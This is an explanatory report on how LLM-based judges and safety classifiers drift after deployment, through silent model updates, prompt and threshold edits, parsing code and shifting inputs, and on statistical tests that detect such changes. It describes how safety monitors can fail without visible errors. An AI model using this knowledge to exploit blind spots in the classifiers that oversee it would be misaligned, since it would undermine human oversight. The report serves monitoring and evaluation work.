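# Detecting gradual drift in LLM-based classifiers and judges after deployment

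## What LLM judges and safety classifiers do, and what counts as drift

An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to score, rank or criticise text, usually another model's output, against written criteria. A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, an answer or a post as allowed or harmful, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Companies use both because there is too much text for people to read. At Netflix, for example, a language model writes short notes that tell members why the service recommends a title, and LLM judges check hundreds of thousands of these notes a week (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*).

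A judge or classifier is an overseer when its verdicts decide what a platform blocks, what it releases or what another model trains on. Developers compare an overseer's verdicts with human labels before launch, but often not afterward. Drift is any change after deployment in how well those verdicts match the intended standard, whatever the cause. The ground truth for an item is the correct verdict under that standard. Developers usually approximate it with careful human labels.

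### From input to verdict

A call to one of the Netflix judges starts with a note, such as one that compares a holiday romance to a film the member has already seen, and metadata on both titles. Code puts these into a user message, which follows a fixed system message that describes the task and has a slot for the rubric of one criterion. The model then generates a reply under decoding settings, mainly temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The reply is a machine-readable record containing a label (pass or fail) and a reason. Netflix runs one judge for each of three mandatory criteria. Code reads the label and sends out notes that pass. If a note fails, the code adds the judge's reason to the writing model's prompt and asks for a new draft, up to three times, before dropping the note.

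Any of these parts can change while the others stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat a judge's score as the product of a measurement pipeline in which the code that reads the reply matters as much as the model. In their experiment with debating judges, the code counted an unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened. Such code can have a large effect. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, kept a model and its outputs fixed and changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 0.232 to 0.566.

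A call to a safety classifier is shorter. In the example in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a developer sends a single frame from a war film to the company's free moderation service, without writing a prompt or setting a temperature. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, a true-or-false flag for each category, and one overall flag. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not, so the cut-off for graphic violence must be above 0.38.

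Developers can also ignore the flags and set their own cut-offs on the raw scores. Suppose a children's site blocks any image that scores above 0.35 for graphic violence, and so blocks this frame. If a new version of the model gives the same frame 0.33, the site lets it through, even though nobody at the site has changed anything. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies built on the scores may need recalibration. How exposed a developer is to these upgrades depends on the model name they use in the request. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page lists an alias ending in "latest" beside a dated version, and requesting the dated one is known as version pinning. Some safety classifiers are language models prompted with a written policy, and these have all the parts of the Netflix judge that can change, plus a threshold.

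### Judge change, input shift and standard change

Write x for an item, y for its ground truth and f(x) for the overseer's verdict, after all parsing and thresholding. P(x) is the mix of items that arrive, and P(y|x) is the chance that the standard gives item x the verdict y. The overseer's agreement with the standard is then

A = Σ P(x) · P(y = f(x) | x), summed over all items x.

Three things on the right-hand side can move, and each gives a kind of drift.

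- Judge change: f changes, so the same item gets a different verdict. The war-film frame that scores 0.38 under one version and 0.33 under the next is an example.
- Input shift: P(x) changes while f stays fixed. Netflix's reviewers found that notes comparing stand-up specials were a recurring trouble spot, so a catalogue that filled up with stand-up could lower the judge's accuracy with no change to the judge.
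- Standard change: P(y|x) changes, so the correct verdict for an old item is now a different one. This happens when a platform rewrites its hate-speech policy and yesterday's permitted joke becomes a violation.

Standards can change without announcement. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" after its experimenters saw people revise their criteria while grading model outputs. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the experimenters tuned a system that proposes research ideas to one wave of human ratings and tested it against a second. They used the change in a control idea's rating to estimate how much the raters' standards had changed.

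The older literature on machine learning has names for two of the three. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, call a change in P(x) virtual drift, which a monitor can detect without labels, and a change in P(y|x) real drift, which typically takes labels to detect. Their scheme leaves out judge change because it assumes that the operator knows when the model changes, but an operator who uses a model through someone else's interface may not know. Terminology also varies. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, found that researchers use "concept shift" both for a change in P(y|x) and for any sudden change.

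"Judge drift" also has more than one meaning. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses it for a change in the judge itself, whether through a silent version update or a new scoring prompt. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an unchanged judge's loss of agreement with the people it stands in for, as the cases or the policy change. A method built to detect one can miss the other. Li's method has the current judge re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items. New kinds of user behaviour never enter that set, so the method would not detect judge drift in the *PromptOps* sense. In this report, "judge change" means that the judge has changed, and "input shift" means that an unchanged judge is facing new material.

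In real deployments, different kinds of drift can occur together. Replacing the model that writes the answers changes the judge's input, and, as *Who Validates the Validators?* points out, the new outputs may also lead people to rethink their criteria.

### Sudden, stepwise and slow drift

Drift also differs in its course over time. A sudden change happens at one moment, as when a provider points an alias at a new model. Slow drift has no such moment: slang, topics and evasive spellings turn over a little every week. Stepwise drift lies between them, a run of small jumps such as monthly model updates or a prompt that five people have edited in turn. (Bayram and colleagues list "stepwise" as another name for incremental drift, the slow and continuous kind. The distinction is worth keeping for overseers, because each step has a date and somebody who approved it.)

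Small losses can add up when each update is compared only with the version before it. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of harmful items, and a rule approves any update that loses no more than one percentage point against the current version. Ten updates can each lose a point and still pass, leaving recall at 80%. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep, which can arise when trials show only that each new drug is not much worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Under simple approval rules with no guarantee on the error rate, performance regularly decayed. Rules that tested candidates against earlier approved versions and accounted for the number of tests run limited the decay while still approving most useful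 updates.

A monitor that compares this week with last week can also miss gradual drift, because its reference window, the earlier data used as the baseline, moves along with the drift. A reference window fixed at launch avoids this problem but resembles current traffic less over time.

### Measures of accuracy

Take 10,000 posts, of which 100 are truly harmful. A classifier flags 80 of the harmful posts and 198 of the harmless ones.

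| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are harmful | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Recall | share of harmful items that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless items that it flags | 198 / 9,900 = 2% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 80 / 278 = 29% |

Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier, so it can change even when the classifier has not. Metric names vary between fields. Kong and colleagues count "pass" as the positive outcome, so their specificity, the share of bad notes that the judge rejects, corresponds to recall in the table.

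Plain accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare. The classifier above is right on 97.8% of posts, and one that never flagged anything would be right on 99%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed share of agreement and p_e for the share that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, p_e is 0.963, so κ is about 0.41, and the classifier that never flags scores exactly 0. Human raters also score below 1. On one set of answer comparisons, Yang and colleagues put the best judge at 0.75 and the human ceiling at 0.92. On another set, with noisier labels, the best judge scored 0.62 and the humans 0.56. They computed kappa for pairwise verdicts only over replies that their code could parse, so changing the parsing code can change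 kappa by changing which items count.

### Flips

The flip rate compares two versions of an overseer with each other and needs no ground truth. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define it as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

the probability that versions t and t+1 give different verdicts on the same item. In practice an operator runs both versions over one fixed set of items and counts the disagreements.

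A flipped verdict may be a correction. Abbas and colleagues note that a nonzero D only identifies items that someone should inspect. Suppose the only verdicts are "allowed" and "harmful" and the standard is fixed. Let b be the share of items whose verdicts change from correct to wrong, and h the share whose verdicts change from wrong to correct. Then D = b + h, while accuracy changes by h − b. If an update makes 3% of verdicts wrong and corrects another 3%, the flip rate is 6% and accuracy is unchanged.

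This kind of cancellation is common. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change when a language model is compressed, or shrunk to use less computing power. It found that accuracy stayed within two points of the original in most cases, while the share of changed answers could be 5% or more. Singh later gathered 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh cautions that exact ties are more likely on such a short test. These models were answering exam questions rather than judging, but the same arithmetic applies to verdicts. A steady average could therefore hide from an overseer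 that a classifier's errors have moved from mild insults to credible threats.

D can include flips that occur without any update. To measure this noise floor, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders. A judge that samples its replies at a temperature above zero adds random flips. A flip rate therefore means little until the operator has compared the old version with itself. D also doesn't measure changes outside the verdict. If a new Netflix judge failed the same notes for worse reasons, D would be zero, but the writing model would be revising its drafts based on bad advice.

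### Why the failure is silent

Counting errors as they happen would settle most of these questions, but the labels needed to do so are missing. Netflix's raters check about 300 notes a week, a small fraction of one per cent of the total. Cerqueira and colleagues call the wait for a label "verification delay" and consider performance monitoring impractical when it is long. Much moderated content never gets a label, because a harmful post that the platform misses gets one only if somebody reports it, and a harmless post that the platform blocks gets one only if its author appeals. Published accuracy figures also become outdated. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) appeared in June 2026 with evaluations from the model's release in September 2024, and it states that they do not cover newer datasets.

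A wrong verdict has the same format as a right one and often comes with a plausible reason. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had two successive versions of a Mistral model score 300 research proposals. The newer version gave 93% of them the same score and had largely lost the ability to tell sound proposals from flawed ones. Its replies parsed without error, were of normal length, and gave reasons specific to each proposal, so a check for crashes or malformed output would not have detected the problem.

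Li observes that a team that sees its product's average score fall cannot tell from the dashboard whether the product got worse or the judge changed. Li's remedy is to have the judge re-score human-labelled items and to apply an e-process to the results. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the team can check at every step without raising the false-alarm rate. Without a check like this, the team may roll back a healthy product, or blame the judge for a real regression and ship it.

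## Changes to the model behind a judge, and how to detect them

A team that suspects its judge has changed can start with the model, though it usually can't inspect the model directly because a provider runs it. The team sends requests to an endpoint, an address where the provider serves a model under a given name, and the provider can change the model without changing the name.

### How a model changes under its user

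In the simplest case, the provider announces an upgrade and the team switches to the new version, either manually or through an alias that switches automatically. Version pinning delays the upgrade only while the provider keeps serving the old version. After that, requests may fail, or the provider may send them to another model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Together AI, which hosts open-weight models (those with public weights), redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Together listed the redirect in its public changelog, but a team that didn't read it would have kept getting replies under the old name.

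Other changes come without notice. A provider may retrain a model to resist a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safety training), or edit the hidden system prompt that precedes every request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, three times in 2025. The company blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third. A provider may also compress a model to save money, for example by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Compression can change many individual answers while accuracy stays level, as the exam comparisons in the previous section showed.

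A judge's outputs can change even if its model's weights stay the same. Computers round when they add, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. That order can vary with the graphics processor, the software and the number of other requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change a verdict when two words are almost equally likely. Faults in the serving infrastructure can do more damage. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded replies from its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A judge running on that model could have given worse verdicts on about one call in six while working normally on the rest.

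*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where a provider swaps one model for another, from changes to an endpoint that the provider still considers to be serving the same model. Pinning a version offers little protection against the second kind.

### What replacement does to verdicts

In tests by Yang and colleagues on four sets of human-labelled answers, most moves to a larger or newer judge model produced no statistically significant change in accuracy. The larger models were Qwen3 judges from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the newer ones were MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7. Yang and colleagues compared each judge with the next one up using McNemar's test, which checks whether the items that only one judge gets right split evenly between the two. After correction for 18 such tests, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B remained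 significant, and only on two datasets: LLMBar and a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. On LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy on the pairwise datasets by more than 2.2 percentage points.

Individual verdicts may still have changed, because the test shows no effect when an upgrade introduces as many errors as it corrects.

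Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, counted the verdicts that got worse when the model behind a judge changed. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model, using successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The judges graded each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, on two public collections with human grades. With one prompt, UMBRELA, the model gives the grade directly. With the other, EXAM, the model rates how well the passage answers each question in a list, and the grade is derived from those ratings.

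Newer model versions did not always grade more accurately. Under UMBRELA, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut the share of exactly correct grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on the first collection and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the second. Under EXAM, the same replacement raised the share by six points on the first collection and one point on the second. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B under EXAM cut the share from 47.9% to 15.2% on the first collection, and the next version, Qwen3.5-9B, raised it to 56.4%. A prompt that a team has validated on one version may therefore fail on the next and work again on the one after.

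When the judge's model changed from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, 28.0% of grades went from right to wrong under UMBRELA and 11.5% under EXAM. The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it fits the accuracy figures only as a share of all grades. On that reading, about 7% of grades went from wrong to right, and the newer model wrongly graded nearly half of the items the older model had graded correctly. Smaller updates caused fewer of these errors. For example, 2.3% of UMBRELA grades went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Yu and colleagues also ran each Gemini Flash version three times, and the share of correct grades varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. Random variation between runs therefore can't explain the changes in accuracy, though it could still explain why some individual grades changed.

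To find out why grades went wrong, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini versions, and checked 50 of its diagnoses by hand. Under UMBRELA, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail, which occurred in 31% of cases. Under EXAM, in 18% of failures, the newer model reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning.

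The Mistral judge described in the previous section, which gave 93% of research proposals the same score, failed in a similar way. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, its lists separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's did. The failure was in turning that assessment into a score. Changing the temperature made no difference, but paraphrasing the scoring prompt restored part of the spread in scores. On 48 code-review items, the same version was more lenient than its predecessor but could still tell good from bad.

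Zhang and Yang call this a loss of resolution. Replacing the model can also shift all scores by about the same amount (a change of origin) or make items trade places in the ranking (a change of order). Moving from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 mostly changed the origin, with the new judge more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. Moving from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 changed the order. The new judge was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. The average difference was only 0.11, so a team that looked only at the average would conclude that little had changed. The change may well be an improvement, since the gap between the judge's scores for clearly sound and clearly flawed proposals grew from 1.00 to 3.92 standard deviations.

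The effect on decisions can be large. If a pipeline kept the top 30% of proposals, changing the judge's version would have replaced 37% of that list for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Part of this is noise, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.68 and 0.82 for two runs of the same Qwen or Gemma version. Between versions, it fell to 0.61 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma. For Mistral it was 0.18, but even two runs of the old Mistral version agreed poorly, with a tau of 0.34. Decisions also changed between pinned versions of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

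A newer judge may score proposals differently because it has more information about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. The gap between versions narrowed by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Switching to a different model can change verdicts in ways that a summary score doesn't show. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had several models label Bluesky posts, with Bluesky's moderation policy in the prompt. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra all had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.92, but their labels differed. Gemini 3.5 labelled as porn some posts that Gemma 4 had labelled as sexual content or sexual cartoons. Of the posts that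 Gemma 4 had labelled as intolerance or threats, Gemini 3.5 labelled many as rude and some as safe. Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 differed on even more labels. Gemini also refused to process as many as 0.7% of these posts in some set-ups, so a team that switches to it needs a rule for missing verdicts.

F1 could barely have distinguished the three models on these posts, because 84% of the posts were harmful and flagging every one would have scored 0.91. On 1,000 random posts, of which 2.7% were harmful, precision was 0.42 for Gemma 4, 0.55 for Gemini 3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-5.6. These figures come from only a few dozen flagged posts per model. If they hold, replacing Gemini 3.5 with GPT-5.6 would raise the share of flags that are mistaken from 45% to 69%. The comparison is between different models, not successive versions of one, so it doesn't measure the effect of a routine update.

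### Classifiers built on another model's embeddings

Some safety classifiers use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and a separate small formula to turn the embedding into a score. If a team updates the language model but keeps the old formula, the formula receives embeddings of a kind it was not trained on.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic. They then added synthetic noise to the embeddings of the test comments instead of updating the language model. They measured the result by AUC, here the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Without noise, AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. Noise of size σ below 0.01 lowered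 it by less than 5%, but noise above 0.02 lowered it to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

The classifier's confidence fell much less, from an average of 0.85 to 0.73. When it reported 90% confidence, it was right 56% of the time. Of its errors, 72% had confidence above 80%. A team that monitored only average confidence could easily miss the failure.

The failure threshold is harder to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as turning the embedding by about 1°. That is right for one of their three kinds of noise, in which they add a single vector of length σ. In the Gaussian kind, they add independent noise to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding. This turns the embedding by about 31°, which makes a collapse less surprising. They caution that real updates may move embeddings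 differently, and they list the size of the drift in production updates as an open question. They recommend retraining the classifier at every model update and testing it on fresh labels, which makes sense whatever the true threshold is.

### Detecting a change from log probabilities

An obvious way to check a model hosted by a provider is to rerun an earlier test on it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues note that this approach takes thousands of queries, and that the versions compared were publicly known to differ. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

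Their own method needs only one token (a word or piece of a word) of output. Before choosing each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few. These log probabilities carry more information than the chosen token. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the reply will usually still be "yes", but the log probability will fall from −0.11 to −0.22.

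1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its top log probabilities. Repeat this N times, because the values fluctuate between identical requests.
2. Collect another N replies at a later date, or from another endpoint.
3. List every token that appears in either set. Where a reply lacks one of them, fill in the lowest log probability in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher.
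4. For each token i, average its log probability over the first set (a_i) and over the second set (b_i).
5. Average the absolute differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|.
6. Pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and compute S again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the S from step 5.

Suppose three tokens average −0.70, −1.20 and −2.50 in March, and −0.72, −1.10 and −2.53 in April. Then S = (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.05. The random splits show whether that is unusually large. If only 3 splits in 1,000 reach 0.05, the p-value is 0.003, and an unchanged endpoint would rarely produce such a difference. An operator who repeats the test every hour needs a stricter rule, because a cut-off of 0.01 would produce about 88 false alarms over the 8,760 tests in a year.

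To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 variants of each of five open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some variants (trained them a little further), removed weights from others, and added noise to the rest. They compared tests by AUC, the chance that a changed model gives a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. The log-probability test had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for re-asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, an earlier method that compares whole replies. The first two scores have overlapping confidence intervals, so the log-probability test's main advantage over the algebra questions is price. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the questions.

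The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. The benchmark did not include quantization, one of the changes a provider has most reason to make without telling users.

In 2025 the same group applied the method to 189 live endpoints from ten providers, querying each one hourly for more than four months. They had no record of when real changes happened, so they set a high alarm threshold. They computed S between consecutive blocks of 24 replies, each covering about a day, and raised an alarm only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means the token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the live monitor was far less sensitive than the test in the benchmark.

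It still found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or slightly under one per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

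### Tests that need only the text

Most services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, returned them. For the rest, a tester can use only the text of the replies.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's Model Equality Testing (2025) compares two samples of replies to the same prompts. In the benchmark above, the testers used 25 prompts, a temperature of 1 and replies of 50 tokens. The method scores the similarity of two replies by the positions at which they have the same token. If both samples come from the same model, replies from different samples should be as similar as replies from the same sample. The test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, measures the shortfall. In squared form it is

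MMD² = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

This works with any service that returns text and can detect many kinds of difference. But at a temperature of 1, most of the variation between replies comes from random sampling, so detecting a small change takes many replies.

The 2026 token-efficient method avoids much of this noise by using carefully chosen prompts. At a temperature of zero, a model should return its most likely token, and for most prompts a small change in the weights leaves that token the same. Chauvin and colleagues therefore look for "border inputs", prompts on which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely. Tiny rounding differences determine which of these tokens is returned, so the reply varies from call to call. A slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and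 the reply settles on one token. They proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes on ordinary prompts but grows without limit on border inputs for almost every kind of small change.

They find border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three more times each at every later check. Three samples are so few that, if two tokens are tied, an unchanged model returns the same token all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. They therefore average the differences from the reference over the five prompts, and in live monitoring they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

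| Method | What the service must return | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability test | log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, temperature 1 | text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Model Equality Testing, temperature 0 | text | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border inputs | text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first three rows come from the 2025 benchmark and the last two from a 2026 version with nine models and a wider range of changes, so the two groups are only roughly comparable. Model Equality Testing performs much better in the 2026 version, where the testers tried more settings for it, but it still costs about 30 times as much as border inputs for a similar score.

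Over 23 days of live monitoring, border inputs revealed lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One was the Together AI redirect, which the company's changelog confirms. A later search of 131 endpoints found border inputs for 78%. It could not work on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which contains the first token. A change can also turn border inputs into ordinary prompts, so the tester may have to search again. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids repeated searches by using one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. It combines the evidence over time with e-values, the building blocks of an e-process.

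### What these tests miss

The live log-probability monitor compared neighbouring days, so it could miss a slow change. If each token's average log probability moved steadily by 0.02 a day, every comparison would give an S of about 0.02, even though the total shift would reach 2.0 after 100 days. A provider might produce this pattern by moving traffic to new servers a few per cent at a time. The border-input method avoids this problem because it keeps a fixed reference. Chauvin and colleagues suggest exploring a CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations until they become noticeable, but did not test one.

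Providers can also obstruct these tests. A provider that recognised the prompt "x" could answer it from stored values, although getting caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive there. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cites an earlier finding that software-only tests do not reliably detect subtle substitutions.

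For a judge, the main limitation is that the model can change without changing the verdicts. At one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The likely cause was a superficial change in the tokenizer, the code that converts between text and tokens, which might not alter any verdicts. An alarm also doesn't show how much harm a real update has done. A sensitive test should respond both to the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and to the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, but under UMBRELA the first spoiled 2.3% of grades and the second spoiled 28.0%.

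If the service returns log probabilities, an operator could make the test measure the judge's verdicts more directly by replacing "x" with some of its own judging prompts, worded so that the first token of the reply is the label. S would then change with the probability of "pass" on those items. The operator would still need items with known correct verdicts to tell whether the judge had become better or worse.

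## Edits to the prompt, the scale and the code that reads the verdict

A team can also change a judge's results without changing the model, by editing the prompt, the scale or the code that reads the reply. People edit these for ordinary reasons, such as clarifying a criterion or saving tokens.

### Wording and examples

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the effect of rewording on 25 judges and 880 items. They gave each item to a judge under two instructions meant to ask the same thing, for example whether a statement is "factually correct" and whether it is "accurate". They also repeated identical prompts to measure the noise floor. The cost of rewording is then

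cost = (agreement between repeats) − (agreement between wordings).

When Llama 3 8B rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5, all its scores stayed the same when the instructions were repeated, but only 66.8% did when they were reworded, a drop in agreement of 33.2 percentage points. Across the judges steady enough to measure, the average drop was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two answers and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Only the first two clearly exceeded two points, the smallest drop the researchers considered meaningful. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, so part of the drop may reflect real differences in meaning.

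Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) made that check in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Their judges read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then labelled the record safe or unsafe. A language model rewrote the policy, and the researchers kept a rewrite as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it preserved the meaning. Moving the exceptions from the clauses they qualify to a section at the front changed 6.4% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.1% for DeepSeek V3.2, beyond the changes seen on reruns. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, showed no extra changes.

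Weng and colleagues also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The switch changed at least three times as many verdicts as any rewrite that kept the policy's meaning, so their conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to cosmetic edits as to real ones seems too strong. Li simulated a silent policy update in a similar way, by giving an unchanged model a stricter scoring prompt.

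Smaller studies have had similar results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges answered ten questions 20 times each under two equivalent prompts, and the majority verdict differed between prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a probe could predict judges' outputs better than chance from the rubric, without the answer. This is only an association, and it may arise because some criteria are harder to meet.

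An edit that makes a judge more accurate still breaks the comparison with scores from before the edit. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that in tests on essay scoring and instruction following, representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to bring judges closer to human raters, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) cites earlier work in which the order of the examples substantially affected performance on classification tasks.

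### Scales and thresholds

Renumbering a scale can change a judge's scores, even though the numbers should be arbitrary labels for the descriptions beside them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and leaving the criteria alone. They then subtracted the new scores from 6 to convert them back to the old scale. Agreement fell more than two points below the rerun level in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks.

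Interpreting these results requires the rerun level, which is the share of scores a judge repeats when nothing has changed. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 each gave about 81% of summaries the same score after the reversal. Gemma's rerun level was 97.7% and GPT-5.4's was 86.2%, so the reversal lowered agreement by 17 points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each item in both directions and averaging, which doubles the number of calls.

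Shortening a scale can make a judge look more consistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues recoded the coherence ratings as high (4 or 5) or low (1 to 3), the average loss from rewording fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. A judge with fewer possible answers has fewer ways to change its answer, so a team that moves from a five-point scale to pass or fail should expect fewer changed verdicts even if the judgements are no better.

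A new threshold has a more predictable effect. It changes the verdict on every item that scores between the old threshold and the new one. If the children's site in the earlier example raised its threshold for graphic violence from 0.35 to 0.40, the war-film frame that scores 0.38 would get through.

### Output format and ties

Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and a team may drop the reasoning to save money. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested this edit by having a pinned version of GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, compare two models' saved answers to 500 prompts. Asking for the label alone raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% and changed the outcome on 41.6% of prompts, though the average score fell by only about 4 points out of 100. A team that discards ties before using the verdicts as training data would lose far more of its data after this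 edit. The shorter prompt also dropped several other instructions, including one to look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the whole cause.

The code determines what counts as a tie. Yorke's judge saw each pair in both orders, and the code averaged the two verdicts. If the judge called a tie in one order and slightly preferred an answer in the other, the code recorded a win for that answer. Counting such cases as ties lowered the share of outcomes that changed on a plain rerun from 21.2% to 19.3%.

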